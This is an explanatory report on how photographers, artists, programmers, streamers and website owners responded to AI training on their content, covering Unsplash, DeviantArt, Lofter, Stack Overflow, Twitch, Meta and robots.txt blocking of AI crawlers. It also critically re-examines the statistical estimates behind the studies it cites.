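After the release, affected users' uploads fell by about 1.1 pictures a month relative to the comparison group, or 38% of their starting rate. The fall was 22% for users with one picture in the set and 45% for users with several. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs. The effect grew after August 2022. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* explains that image generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available at that time and made the public more aware of generative AI.

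The release also reduced the variety of new pictures by around 4% and increased repetition by 2.5% over three years, according to Esade. These effects are much smaller than the fall in uploads. The researchers compared pictures by their keywords. Keywords are a rough guide to content, because two photographers can use the same words for very different pictures of a lake.

Peukert and colleagues contradict themselves on two points. They conclude that affected users were more likely to leave the site, but their description of account deletions is the reverse of the figures in their table. They also estimate that Unsplash would lose half its uploads if it released its whole catalogue, according to the introduction, or 39%, according to the results. The 39% figure is closer to their main estimate.

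### Amounts and percentages

A more serious problem is that one group uploaded far more pictures than the other to begin with. The main estimate assumes that, without the release, uploads in both groups would have changed by the same number of pictures. If they would instead have fallen by the same percentage, the more active group would have had the larger drop in uploads, and the estimate would count the difference as an effect of the release.

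The table shows what would happen if uploads halved in both groups for a reason unrelated to AI. The first two rows differ because the study's tables give affected users a starting rate of 2.90, while one of its graphs gives 3.44.

| Affected users | Uploads before, affected | Uploads before, comparison | Apparent effect of an equal 50% fall | Effect the study reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, from the graph | 3.44 | 1.33 | −1.06 | −1.1 |
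| All, from the tables | 2.90 | 1.33 | −0.79 | −1.1 |
| One picture in the set | 1.40 | 1.33 | −0.04 | −0.3 |

An equal percentage fall in both groups could therefore produce most or nearly all of the main result, even if no photographer cared about the release. It could not produce the result for users with one picture in the set, because they started at almost the same rate as the comparison group. Their 22% fall is therefore the most trustworthy of the linear estimates.

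The same problem affects the other comparisons. If uploads in both groups were 50% lower at first and 70% lower after August 2022, the apparent effect would grow from 0.79 to 1.10 pictures a month even if no one reacted to image generators. Users with several pictures in the set started above 2.90 pictures a month, so an equal percentage fall would also make them seem to react more strongly than users with one. Professionals would seem to react more strongly than amateurs if they had uploaded more to begin with.

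Peukert and colleagues found that the gap between the groups was stable before August 2020. This is good evidence that the groups were not already drifting apart, but it does not show whether to compare changes in amounts or in percentages. When uploads in both groups are flat, both have changed by zero pictures and by 0%, so the two assumptions fit equally well. They give different results only once uploads start to fall.

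### The proportional estimates

Poisson regression, a method for analysing counts, compares percentage changes instead. Let A₀ and A₁ be the affected group's average uploads before and after the release, and C₀ and C₁ those of the comparison group. In the simplest case, the estimated effect is

(A₁ / A₀) / (C₁ / C₀) − 1

If uploads halve in both groups, this is 0.5 / 0.5 − 1, or zero, whatever their starting rates.

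An appendix to the Unsplash study gives Poisson estimates. With all users included, affected users' uploads rose by 6% relative to the comparison group. Uploads fell by 5% when the most active 1% of uploaders were left out. Both changes could be due to chance. The fall was 16% without the most active 5% of uploaders and 18% without the most active 10%. When the researchers left out the same users but compared amounts, the estimates stayed between 40% and 45%.

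The two methods probably disagree so much because uploads fell steeply, and by similar proportions, in both groups. A rough calculation from the starting rates in the tables shows how affected users could have both lost 1.1 pictures a month and gained 6% relative to comparison users. Comparison users would have gone from 1.33 uploads a month to about 0.36, and affected users from 2.90 to about 0.83, which are both falls of more than 70%. With the starting rate from the graph, both falls are still more than half.

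Leaving out the most active users makes such a difference because a few people can outweigh everyone else in an average. If 99 photographers upload two pictures a month each and one uploads 200, the total is 398. If the 99 then halve their uploads and the other photographer goes up to 300, the total rises to 399, even though almost everyone has cut back.

The release probably made ordinary photographers upload about a fifth less. The estimates for one-picture users and the Poisson estimates without the most active users both point to a fall of about this size. There is no good evidence for a fall of 40%, and it is unclear whether the release reduced the total number of pictures Unsplash received. The loss may have been small for a developer collecting as many pictures as possible, but it was larger for one that wanted pictures from many different photographers.

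### The same photographers on Instagram

Many of the photographers also posted on Instagram, where Unsplash's decision did not apply. If the affected users had become busier or lost interest in photography, they should have posted less on Instagram too. If they had moved their work elsewhere, they might have posted more on Instagram. The researchers found no significant change in their Instagram posting and concluded that the photographers were reacting to Unsplash.

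The Instagram comparison does not solve the problem of unequal starting rates. Among photographers who used both sites, affected users had uploaded 2.00 pictures a month to Unsplash and comparison users 0.81. On Instagram the rates were 0.97 and 0.90. If everyone had halved their activity on both sites, affected users would seem to have lost 0.60 pictures a month more than comparison users on Unsplash, but only 0.04 more on Instagram. The comparison would therefore have shown little difference on Instagram whether or not the release had an effect. It is better evidence that photographers did not move to Instagram in large numbers.

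### Digital artists on DeviantArt

DeviantArt, an online art community with more than 75 million members, made a more provocative change on 11 November 2022, when it introduced an image generator, DreamUp, and included all the art on the site in the training data unless the artist opted out. After two days of protest, it announced that it would exclude everyone's work by default. Some artists had already closed their accounts, and in January 2023 artists sued DeviantArt and two AI companies.

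*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared 4,388 digital artists on the site with 559 makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts. None of them labelled any of their work as made with AI. After DreamUp arrived, the digital artists published 21% fewer works relative to the craft artists, by a Poisson estimate. When Lin compared amounts instead, the fall was 12% and could have been due to chance.

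Unequal starting rates are less of a worry here. Digital artists had published 1.43 works a month and craft artists 1.97, so an equal percentage fall in both groups would have looked like a relative increase among digital artists. Lin also suspects the true effect is larger, because the sample is missing artists who closed their accounts before the data was collected, about ten months later.

DeviantArt also included photographs by the craft artists, the study's comparison group, in the training data, so both groups were in the same position on consent. The main difference was how easily AI could imitate their work. An image generator can produce a dragon in a digital artist's style, but it cannot make a necklace. The study therefore measures how much more digital artists reacted than craft artists did, and it misses any anger that both groups felt.

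Other image generators had appeared that summer, including Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and these could have discouraged digital artists everywhere. To check this, Lin looked at 1,467 artists who also had professional or business accounts on Instagram. Digital artists' output fell by 24% on DeviantArt and by 6% on Instagram, again relative to craft artists. The estimates are uncertain enough that the gap between them could be due to chance. The gap is clearer when the 1% of artists whose output had varied most are excluded, with declines of 32% and 7%. Digital artists probably held work back from DeviantArt in particular rather than making less of it.

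The photographers' works received about as many views and downloads as before, relative to those of craft artists, so losing their audience doesn't seem to be why they held back. If competition from AI worried them, they probably expected it to come later.

### Fewer works of the same quality

Withholding would do more damage to the data if artists kept back their best work. Lin tested this by matching the same artists' works across DeviantArt and Instagram and counting likes and comments on Instagram. Artists had always been selective about what they posted on DeviantArt, and the works they posted on both sites got more likes and comments than those they posted only on Instagram. This gap would have shrunk if artists had begun to hide their best work from DeviantArt, but it did not change significantly.

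Lin also divided the digital artists into three groups by how often people had downloaded their earlier work. Output fell by 21% in the top group, 27% in the middle group and 16% in the bottom group. These differences could be due to chance, so there is no clear sign that the most downloaded artists withdrew more than the others. All the artists had appeared in the site's daily selection of featured work, so the study cannot show whether they reacted differently from beginners.

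Another reason the mix of work on the site changed is that artists who used AI published 55% to 60% more after DreamUp arrived. They were only about 11% of the featured artists, but they were already more productive, at 5.26 works a month. The table gives a rough illustration by applying Lin's estimates to the artists' earlier output. It is rough because the estimates are relative to craft artists.

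| Digital artists | Works a month before | Change | Works a month after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,388 who did not use AI | 6,275 | −21% | 4,957 |
| 539 who used AI | 2,835 | +55% | 4,394 |
| Total | 9,110 | +3% | 9,351 |

The total hardly changes, but the AI users' share rises from 31% to 47%. Lin counted anyone with at least one AI-tagged work as an AI user, so not all of these users' works came from a generator. Even so, a developer who only counted new images would miss the loss of human work. Lin cites research finding that models deteriorate when developers train them repeatedly on the output of other models. A developer could lose good training data in this way even if the remaining artists' work did not get worse.

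### A generator and a ban in China

Two Chinese art sites made opposite decisions about AI-generated images in early 2023. Graffiti Kingdom banned them on 22 February, and on 6 March Lofter launched a tool that made profile pictures from written prompts. Hongxian Huang, Runshan Fu and Anindya Ghose studied both decisions in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*.

On launch day, Lofter said it had trained the tool on open-source data, not on its users' work. It restricted the tool the next day and withdrew it the day after that. Two public apologies followed, but artists still uploaded less. The study's appendix, *Online Appendix A Platform AI Policies*, reports that output fell about 9% in the first month and 16% in each of the next two. In a six-month version of the analysis, output was still about 7% lower in the sixth month. On Graffiti Kingdom, output rose by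 1% to 2% in the first two months.

These percentages understate the changes because they refer to the number of works plus one. The researchers added one before taking logarithms because many artists upload nothing in a given month, and zero has no logarithm. If an artist's average falls from 1 work to 0.5, her output falls by 50%, but the figure in the analysis falls from 2 to 1.5, or by only 25%.

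Each site's decision applied to all its members, so none could serve as an unaffected group. The researchers instead compared people who had been on the site for the same length of time. For example, artists who first posted 12 months before Lofter launched its tool had their 13th to 15th months after the launch. Artists who first posted 15 to 19 months before the launch had gone through those same months without the tool, so their uploads show what to expect at that stage without it.

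The two groups reached that stage at different dates, so the estimate could include the effects of anything else that changed on Lofter in early 2023. When the researchers instead compared the same artists in 2022 and 2023, the falls were smaller, between 5% and 10%. The rise on Graffiti Kingdom is some evidence against a general slump among Chinese artists. But the changes on the two sites may not be independent, since artists who used both could have moved their work from Lofter to Graffiti Kingdom, which had banned AI.

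### Consent, competition and disbelief

The appendix also gives Poisson estimates, which allow a comparison of all four sites on the same scale. The comparison groups and periods differ, so small differences between the sites mean little.

| Site | Decision | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Unsplash | Released members' pictures for AI training | +6% with all users, −18% without the most active 10% |
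| DeviantArt | Added an image generator and briefly included everyone's work in its training data by default | −21% |
| Lofter | Added an image generator, said it had not used members' work, and withdrew it | −23%, −45% and −44% in the first three months |
| Graffiti Kingdom | Banned AI-generated images | +19%, +13% and −7% in the first three months |

Only the first of Graffiti Kingdom's three figures is clearly more than chance.

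Output fell most on Lofter, the one site with an image generator that denied having trained it on members' work. A company can therefore lose contributions over AI even if it says it hasn't used its contributors' data. One explanation is that artists, who couldn't check what Lofter had used, didn't believe the denial. That would be distrust in the sense that matters here. But artists who believed the denial could still have disliked the tool.

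Huang and colleagues argue that artists took each decision as a signal of how much the site valued human work and how much competition from AI they should expect. This explanation does not depend on the training data. In *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026), NYU Stern's summary of the research, they suggest that companies in nearly every industry will send similar signals to their workers. On Lofter, the cutbacks were largest among artists who were popular, also used other sites, or disliked AI. Popular artists may have had the most to lose from imitation, and those with accounts elsewhere could leave more easily.

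The artists' own posts give some support to this view. The researchers used a language model to identify the reasons given in posts that opposed AI art, and the three main ones were the risk of replacement, the poor quality of AI images, and copyright infringement. The model's instructions listed "opaque training" as an example of a reason, but it was not among the top three. Copyright complaints can include suspicions about hidden training, so secrecy may have played some part. Human annotators also classified about 100 of the posts, and the model agreed with the majority of annotators 81% of the time.

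Nobody asked the Unsplash photographers why they uploaded less, so the best clue is who joined Unsplash+, a paid service that does not allow AI training on its pictures. Esade reports that affected photographers were three times as likely as the others to join. Some of them probably wanted that protection. But they had also been more than twice as active as the others before the release, and active photographers would have been more likely to join a new service anyway. The prospect of income may also have attracted them.

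If competition was the main concern, openness about the training data would not have prevented most of these losses. To test whether asking for consent would have helped, Unsplash could have asked a random half of the photographers for permission before the release and included the other half without asking. If the half that was asked, including those who refused, later uploaded more than the other half, the difference would be due to being asked.

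## Protests on Stack Overflow, Twitch and Meta's platforms

The photographers and digital artists mostly held back new work. After Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, made a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, some users also tried to remove or spoil their existing posts. Two more disputes followed in 2026. In August the video-streaming site Twitch said that its owner, Amazon, would train AI on streamers' content by default. In October Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced terms that would let it use content from its business customers' websites.

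### Defaced answers on Stack Overflow

Volunteers on Stack Overflow answer each other's questions under a licence that lets anyone reuse the posts, provided they credit the author and share adaptations on the same terms. AI developers were using the posts well before 2024. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* that the training data for Meta's early LLaMA model included posts from Stack Exchange, the network to which Stack Overflow belongs. Stack Overflow's deal with OpenAI gave OpenAI continuous access to the posts through a subscription service and let Stack Overflow use OpenAI's models in its own products.

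*Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stack Overflow's announcement of its OpenAI partnership received 1,065 more downvotes than upvotes. One user quoted in ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* planned to "delete/deface my answers one by one". Stack Overflow allows deletion only in exceptional cases, so some people replaced their answers with protest messages or gibberish.

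Stack Overflow moderators restored the original text of altered posts and suspended the users who had changed them. The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the moderators regarded the posts as collective work, and that one user got a seven-day ban for changing his top-rated answers. On Server Fault, a sister site, the moderator yagmoth555 wrote that staff had asked for 30-day suspensions at the first offence, without a warning, because repairing the posts could take a long time. The moderator thought the timing suggested a link to the OpenAI deal but wasn't certain.

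Nobody has published a count of the damaged posts. Scholtz and colleagues found a spike in rollbacks, in which moderators return a post to an earlier version, but each rollback also repairs the damage. If 1,000 users had each defaced 50 answers and nobody had restored them, the damage would have affected 50,000 of the site's more than 58 million posts, or less than 0.1%. The protesters chose some of their best answers, so the share of value lost would have been higher. But Stack Overflow publishes its posts as a download, so anyone with an older copy still had the originals.

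Moderators had gone on strike a year earlier, from June to August 2023, because the company had overturned a ban on AI-generated answers without consulting them. Their strike had a clearer effect, as the number of questions they closed as unsuitable fell noticeably. Their complaint was about AI-written text on the site, though, not about what the company did with their data.

### What the contributors objected to

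The OpenAI deal was public, so only its details could have been unclear. Users asked whether it covered the whole network or only Stack Overflow, and how a chatbot would credit the people whose answers it was trained on. Tom's Hardware's *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* reports that some wanted ChatGPT to name its sources, while others claimed a right under European law to have their posts erased.

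Scholtz and colleagues collected 328 comments, questions and answers about four of Stack Overflow's AI announcements and analysed 81 of them closely. Contributors complained that they got no credit or payment and had no say, and they distrusted the company's talk of "socially responsible AI". Some called the partnerships opaque. Of the reactions about payment, 99% were negative, as were 98% of those about credit and 84% of those about control over one's work. These percentages cover only people who commented, and users with no objection had little reason to comment.

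The protesters expressed distrust and complained of secrecy, but they always also objected that they had not consented and felt that a company was selling volunteers' work. Telling the volunteers more about the contract would not have given them a veto or a share of the money.

### The larger fall in questions

Stack Overflow had been losing activity since long before the protest. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these annual totals:

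| Year | New questions | Change from the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

Users asked 969 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, compared with 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 207,169 in March 2014, the site's peak (Cornelißen, 2026, *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*). These counts are inexact because the database leaves out deleted questions and the totals change with the date of the query. PPC Land, using an earlier query, has 1,442 questions for July 2026 where Cornelißen has 1,175. Deletions could explain that difference, but not why the count for December 2025 rose from 3,314 in PPC Land's query to 4,166 in Cornelißen's. These discrepancies are small compared with the overall decline.

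The number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by almost half between 2014 and the launch of ChatGPT. Many programmers blame the site's culture, in which moderators quickly closed questions as duplicates and beginners were treated harshly.

In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were Stack Overflow's Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts, whose users had trouble getting access to ChatGPT, and two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at. Using difference-in-differences, they estimated that ChatGPT lowered weekly posts on Stack Overflow by an average of 15.6% over six months, and by about 25% by the end of that period.

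Those six months ended before the moderators' strike and a year before the OpenAI deal, so neither protest can explain the drop. *Good Question!* (2026), a study of why people contribute to such sites, cites research that found no comparable drop in Reddit's programming communities, where people have stronger social ties. If programmers had posted less because they were angry that ChatGPT had learned from their posts, activity should have fallen there too, since Reddit posts were also a source of training data.

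The protest may have contributed to the steeper falls in questions in 2024 and 2025, but chatbots were also improving quickly in those years. The protesters were defacing answers, and someone who stops answering out of anger doesn't directly reduce the number of questions. A better test would be to compare how many answers critics of the deal wrote before and after May 2024 with how many equally active users who hadn't criticised it wrote, since both groups had access to the same chatbots. The critics might have been closer to quitting anyway, but the site's public records would show whether their activity had already been falling.

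### Harder questions, but fewer of them

By some measures, the remaining contributions improved. Han and colleagues used an AI model to classify 54,600 questions about the programming language Python, asked between two years before ChatGPT's release and three years after it. Basic questions fell from 33.5% of the total to 6.7%, and advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The code in the questions also became more complex. Basic and intermediate questions declined mainly on common topics, for which chatbots had plenty of training data, which fits the explanation that people now take their easy questions to a chatbot.

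These are shares of a shrinking total. The table applies them to the whole site's monthly counts, which gives only rough estimates because Python questions may differ from the rest.

| Difficulty | November 2022 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 36,600 | 280 | −99% |
| Intermediate | 58,200 | 1,460 | −97% |
| Advanced | 16,400 | 2,240 | −86% |

The average question became harder, but users still posted far fewer advanced questions. Harder questions are also not necessarily better. Votes on posts, which reflect what users find useful, did not change significantly in the first months after ChatGPT appeared, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues concluded that quality had stayed about the same.

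Findings differ on who left. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research in which newer users accounted for most of the decline and experienced contributors remained active. If the protests had caused the decline, we would expect established users to leave, since they had the most work at stake. But Amir (2026), in *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'*, reports that experts were leaving and quality was decaying. These findings could both be true if they refer to different periods, or if questions got harder while fewer experts were there to answer them.

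The data also changed for reasons unrelated to distrust. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) tracked words typical of chatbots in answers across the network. Their use rose more on sites with a lot of code, even among 9,573 regular authors who had posted both before and after ChatGPT's release. Some of them probably used chatbots to write or polish their answers, while others may have picked up the vocabulary. A developer who wants human writing can therefore get worse data even from contributors who have no complaint about the site.

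### Twitch and the default setting

In May 2026 a user of Twitch's feedback forum asked for AI training to be optional and switched off by default. The request later had more than 13,000 votes, compared with about 250 for other popular suggestions, according to Tubefilter's *If it was opt-in, nobody would opt in*. In early August, rumours circulated for a week that Amazon was using streams to train its models.

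Twitch confirmed the rumours on 12 August. 404 Media's *Twitch is Mining Peoples' Streams to Train Amazon's AI* describes a new switch at the bottom of the security settings page, already turned on for everyone and labelled "Allow your channel content to train generative AI content models at Amazon".

In a live stream about the change, viewers kept asking why they had to opt out. Mike Minton, Twitch's chief product officer, replied, "If it was opt-in, nobody would opt in." According to Aftermath's *Twitch Says Quiet Part Out Loud*, he also said that dozens of companies were probably already training on public streams, with or without permission, and that he expected creators' concerns to fade as they had with earlier technologies. Mary Kish, the head of community, said that training on such content was an industry standard, so moving to another site wouldn't help. She also presented the opt-out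 switch as a concession to users who didn't want to train AI, and said she had opted out her own channel.

Minton was probably exaggerating. More than 90% of the people in the Swiss chatbot experiment agreed to donate their conversations, although they were helping a university project and not Amazon. But a default matters a great deal even when opinions are divided. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 streamers are willing to help train AI, 300 are opposed, and the rest have no opinion or haven't heard about it. Suppose also that half of those with an opinion will change a setting they don't like.

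| Opinion | Streamers | Included under opt-in | Included under opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| No opinion or unaware | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Opposed | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 850 |

In this example, Amazon would get content from 17 times as many streamers under opt-out as under opt-in, and that larger group would be much more representative of Twitch's streamers. A company that cares only about the quality of its training data therefore has a good reason to choose the default that people like less, as long as few of them leave. The 15% opt-out rate would also understate the opposition by half.

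### What Twitch left unclear

Streamers could not find out whether Amazon had already used their content. Minton answered "Yeah, for sure" when asked at a 2024 event whether Amazon trained AI on Twitch, according to TechSpot (2026). In the stream two years later, he said that Twitch itself had not trained models and that he didn't know what Amazon had done. TechSpot concludes that Amazon had been using Twitch content for years. The 2024 remark is good evidence that some training took place, but it doesn't show which content Amazon used or for which models.

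Twitch deletes recordings after at most 60 days, so Tubefilter reasons that a streamer who opts out promptly would lose only the last 60 days of video to Amazon. This is right only if Amazon has not kept copies of earlier streams.

The future use was also vague. Kish said a list of 500 possible uses wouldn't help anyone. Viewers who opt out aren't protected when they write in the chat of a streamer who hasn't opted out. Twitch had no plans to label channels, so viewers who object can't tell where it is safe to chat.

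There are no public figures on how many streamers opted out or left. Twitch evidently expected to count opt-outs, because Kish told viewers that the numbers would help staff show that the community did not want AI. Tubefilter later reported that viewership was higher than a year earlier, which makes a mass departure of viewers unlikely. Some streamers could still have quit, however, and viewership does not measure how much of the content Amazon may use.

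### Meta's terms for businesses

The dispute over Meta's new commercial terms concerned content from outside its own platforms. According to *Here's How to Object to Meta's AI Training* (Cole, 2026), the terms would have let Meta use content from websites that businesses had connected to their accounts. Meta could have used this content to "develop, improve, research, train" its products, among other purposes. Meta had published the change, but Cole describes it as buried in the terms, and many people learned of it from the journalism site Nieman Lab.

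Artists, journalists and small businesses protested. Meta moved the start date from 30 October to 20 November, removed the word "train" and limited the permission to "advertising and business products". EconoTimes' *Norwegian Publishers Ask Court to Pause Meta Terms Over AI Concerns* (2026) reports Meta's defence that the rules concerned such products, not the scraping of news.

A shop owner reading the revised terms could not tell whether Meta had given up training AI on her website or had only stopped mentioning it. The terms still allowed Meta to use the content to develop products, and advertising products can include generative AI. Another document Meta was updating at the time dealt specifically with generative AI for making adverts.

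Ten Norwegian media companies took Meta to court that October, with support from the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association (MBL). On 28 October the Oslo District Court suspended the new terms until a final ruling, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026). Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, also said it would investigate. In early November Meta paused the change everywhere and kept its existing terms while it consulted further, according to Cole's *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause* (2026).

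MBL's head, Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, argued that Meta was using media companies' investments to build AI services that compete with them, according to AFP's *Norway media take legal action to block Meta from using content* (2026). This, rather than secrecy, was the publishers' main complaint. A clearer contract would not have removed it and might have strengthened it.

Individuals had fewer options. Some Instagram users in Britain and the EU filled in a form objecting to the use of their information for AI, and Meta approved their requests. Cole, whose accounts are American, could not see the option from the United States. It appeared when she made her computer seem to be in London or Belgium, but selecting it produced an error message saying that the form was available in certain regions. The form concerns personal data, which European law protects, so it might not cover a company's website.

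Since the new terms never took effect, nobody could measure their effect on the data Meta collected. Some businesses may have disconnected their websites in advance, but no one has published a count. Website owners can also block AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, without waiting for a court. For now, the pause prevents Meta from getting whatever new content the terms would have given it, including content from businesses unaware of the terms.

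### Objecting without leaving

Many contributors stay on a site even when a protest petition draws 13,000 votes. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) help explain why. They interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, and use the term "reluctant data contributor" for someone who would withdraw their data from AI training if they knew about it and had the choice.

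One of them, Sabrina, is a volunteer moderator on a platform whose content trains language models. She knows this and dislikes it, but sees no option besides leaving the community or accepting the use of her data. She cannot keep helping people she cares about without also helping AI developers. Sabrina insisted that continuing to moderate did not mean she consented. She also said that many of her fellow moderators weren't thinking about AI training at all.

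Leaving would also achieve little for her. Her past work would remain in the training data, and losing one volunteer would barely affect the platform. Twitch streamers may also lose their audience and income if they move to another site, where a different company might train on their videos anyway.

The interviews cannot show how common such reluctance is. The researchers recruited partly through advocacy mailing lists and moderator forums, where people probably have stronger views than average. They also accepted only people who had worked on or contributed to AI in the previous two years, which excluded anyone who had left in protest before then. They did not examine whether reluctant contributors did worse work.

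Many people who resent an AI developer probably still give it good data, because they are making something for an audience they care about. Sabrina moderates for the other members, so careless work would hurt them first. A streamer who performs badly to spite Amazon loses viewers, and a newspaper can't print false stories to mislead Meta's models. The users who defaced their answers on Stack Overflow inconvenienced any programmer who needed those answers.

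Unlike people who post for each other, crowdworkers produce data only for a client. Katie, another interviewee, labelled data on MTurk until a task with photos of border crossings made her wonder what her work was for. She stopped, and later campaigned for data workers' rights. If she had needed the money and carried on, careless labels would have harmed only the client. Resentment is therefore more likely to spoil data that people produce only for the AI developer than data they produce for each other.

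Online communities can still lose data slowly. A moderator who stays for her friends may leave when they do, and a programmer who dislikes the OpenAI deal may never write a first answer. Neither would appear in a count of accounts closed in the week of a protest, and on Stack Overflow they would be very hard to distinguish from people who simply switched to a chatbot.

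## Websites that block AI crawlers and laws that require disclosure

A moderator like Sabrina, who dislikes AI training, can only leave her community or accept the training. Someone who runs a website can also ask AI developers not to crawl it, using a text file called robots.txt. Archived copies of these files show when each site began to object and to which developers, so researchers don't need to survey site owners to study how they withhold data.

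### How a crawler gathers pages

A crawler downloads each page on a list of web addresses and adds any links it finds there to the list. Search engines use crawlers too. Many AI developers also rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has stored hundreds of billions of pages since 2008.

Before downloading anything else, a well-behaved crawler fetches the site's robots.txt file and looks for rules addressed to its own name. If it finds none, it follows any rules addressed to all crawlers. An owner who doesn't want OpenAI to train on her site can write:

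```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site. Large AI companies now use different names for different purposes, as Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, describe:

| Company | Training | Search | Fetching a page for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
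| Perplexity | None listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |

A shop can therefore refuse GPTBot but allow OAI-SearchBot, so that ChatGPT can still find its products.

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, since a web server normally sends a page to any program that requests it unless the owner also sets up a technical barrier such as a firewall. Search engines had their own reasons to comply. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Consent in Crisis* that the file steers crawlers away from useless pages, such as endless calendars, and that site owners have less reason to obstruct crawlers that respect it.

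Search engines also send visitors to the sites they crawl, while AI products may send few. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for paid access to websites, cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 Americans' browsing in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and a source cited in the summary in 1%. When it didn't, they clicked an ordinary result in 15%. The summaries may not account for the whole gap, because Google may show them for questions that need less reading anyway. Still, a site owner who expects to lose visitors has a reason to block AI crawlers even if she knows exactly what they do.

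### Who took what

Any program can call itself GPTBot, so a site owner who sees that name in her server's log can't tell from the name alone whether the real GPTBot downloaded her pages. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), a study of robots.txt on news sites, cites research in which some of the crawlers that seemed to break the rules were impostors.

Owners may not be able to tell from the log why a page was collected, either. For example, they can name Google-Extended in robots.txt to refuse some uses of their pages in Google's generative AI, but it is not a separate crawler. Googlebot, Google's search crawler, collects the pages either way, so its visits look the same whether or not Google uses the pages for AI.

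A developer may also get a page from Common Crawl without ever visiting the site. Common Crawl follows robots.txt only as it stands when it visits, so pages it collected in 2019 can still be in its archive even if the owner blocked it in 2024. Other websites may have republished the owner's articles too, and the owner's robots.txt file doesn't apply to those sites.

### The surge of 2023 and 2024

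The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces where AI training data comes from, published the first large audit of websites' restrictions on AI crawlers in 2024. Longpre and colleagues examined 14,000 web domains behind three public training sets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 were the largest sources, and the researchers drew the other 10,000 at random from the ten million domains that all three sets shared. They used archived copies of the sites' robots.txt files and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

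They measured restrictions in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. A token counted as restricted if the site it came from barred at least one of the main AI developers or web archives from all its pages.

| Share of tokens restricted by robots.txt | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All three training sets | About 1% | 5–7% |
| Largest sources | Under 3% | 20–33% |
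| News sites among the largest sources | 3% | Nearly 45% |

Within a year, websites newly restricted about 5% of all tokens in C4 and at least 28% of the tokens from its largest and best-maintained sources.

These figures overstate what any single developer would lose by complying, because they count a site as restricted if it barred even one crawler. Among C4's largest sources, sites barred OpenAI from 25.9% of tokens, Anthropic from 13.3%, Google's AI products from 9.8% and Meta from 4.1%. Terms of service restricted more of C4 (45%), but most crawlers don't take them into account.

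The surge came directly after OpenAI and Google introduced the names GPTBot and Google-Extended in 2023. Site owners can't single out a crawler without knowing its name, so these companies probably lost access to some pages because they had been open about their crawlers. Longpre and colleagues note that the differences between developers tend to favour the less well-known ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if secrecy made developers lose data. But public awareness of ChatGPT was also growing in those months, and the audit can't separate that effect from the effect of the new names.

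### Blocking in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues filtered FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, to remove every site that barred AI crawlers (*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, 2025). This cut the collection's tokens by 8%. The 2024 audit covered different datasets, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how fast blocking grew.

Mehri and colleagues found far less blocking among startups. On 7 October 2026 they checked a random sample of software and finance companies backed by the investor Y Combinator and got a usable result for 569 of them. Of these sites, 18 (3.2%) blocked a training crawler and three blocked an AI search crawler. The files of 467 sites didn't mention AI crawlers. The researchers run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers. They released their data with the sites' names removed.

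Startups and newspapers face the same AI developers, who are equally secretive with both about training. But a startup uses its website to advertise, while a newspaper sells its articles. This difference suggests that owners' decisions about whether to block crawlers depend more on what they stand to lose than on how much developers tell them.

The startup data offer only weak evidence that sites are more likely to block undocumented crawlers. The most frequently blocked crawler was Bytespider, for which TikTok's owner ByteDance publishes no documentation. Fifteen sites blocked it, while 11 blocked GPTBot, which OpenAI does document, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. In the 2024 audit, OpenAI was the most restricted developer.

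Owners also can't be sure that a block will work. Mehri and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put different robots.txt files on their own servers. Compliance varied between types of crawler and fell as the rules became stricter. *Is Misinformation More Open?* cites another finding, that the major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt. Both findings can be true if most violations come from lesser-known crawlers.

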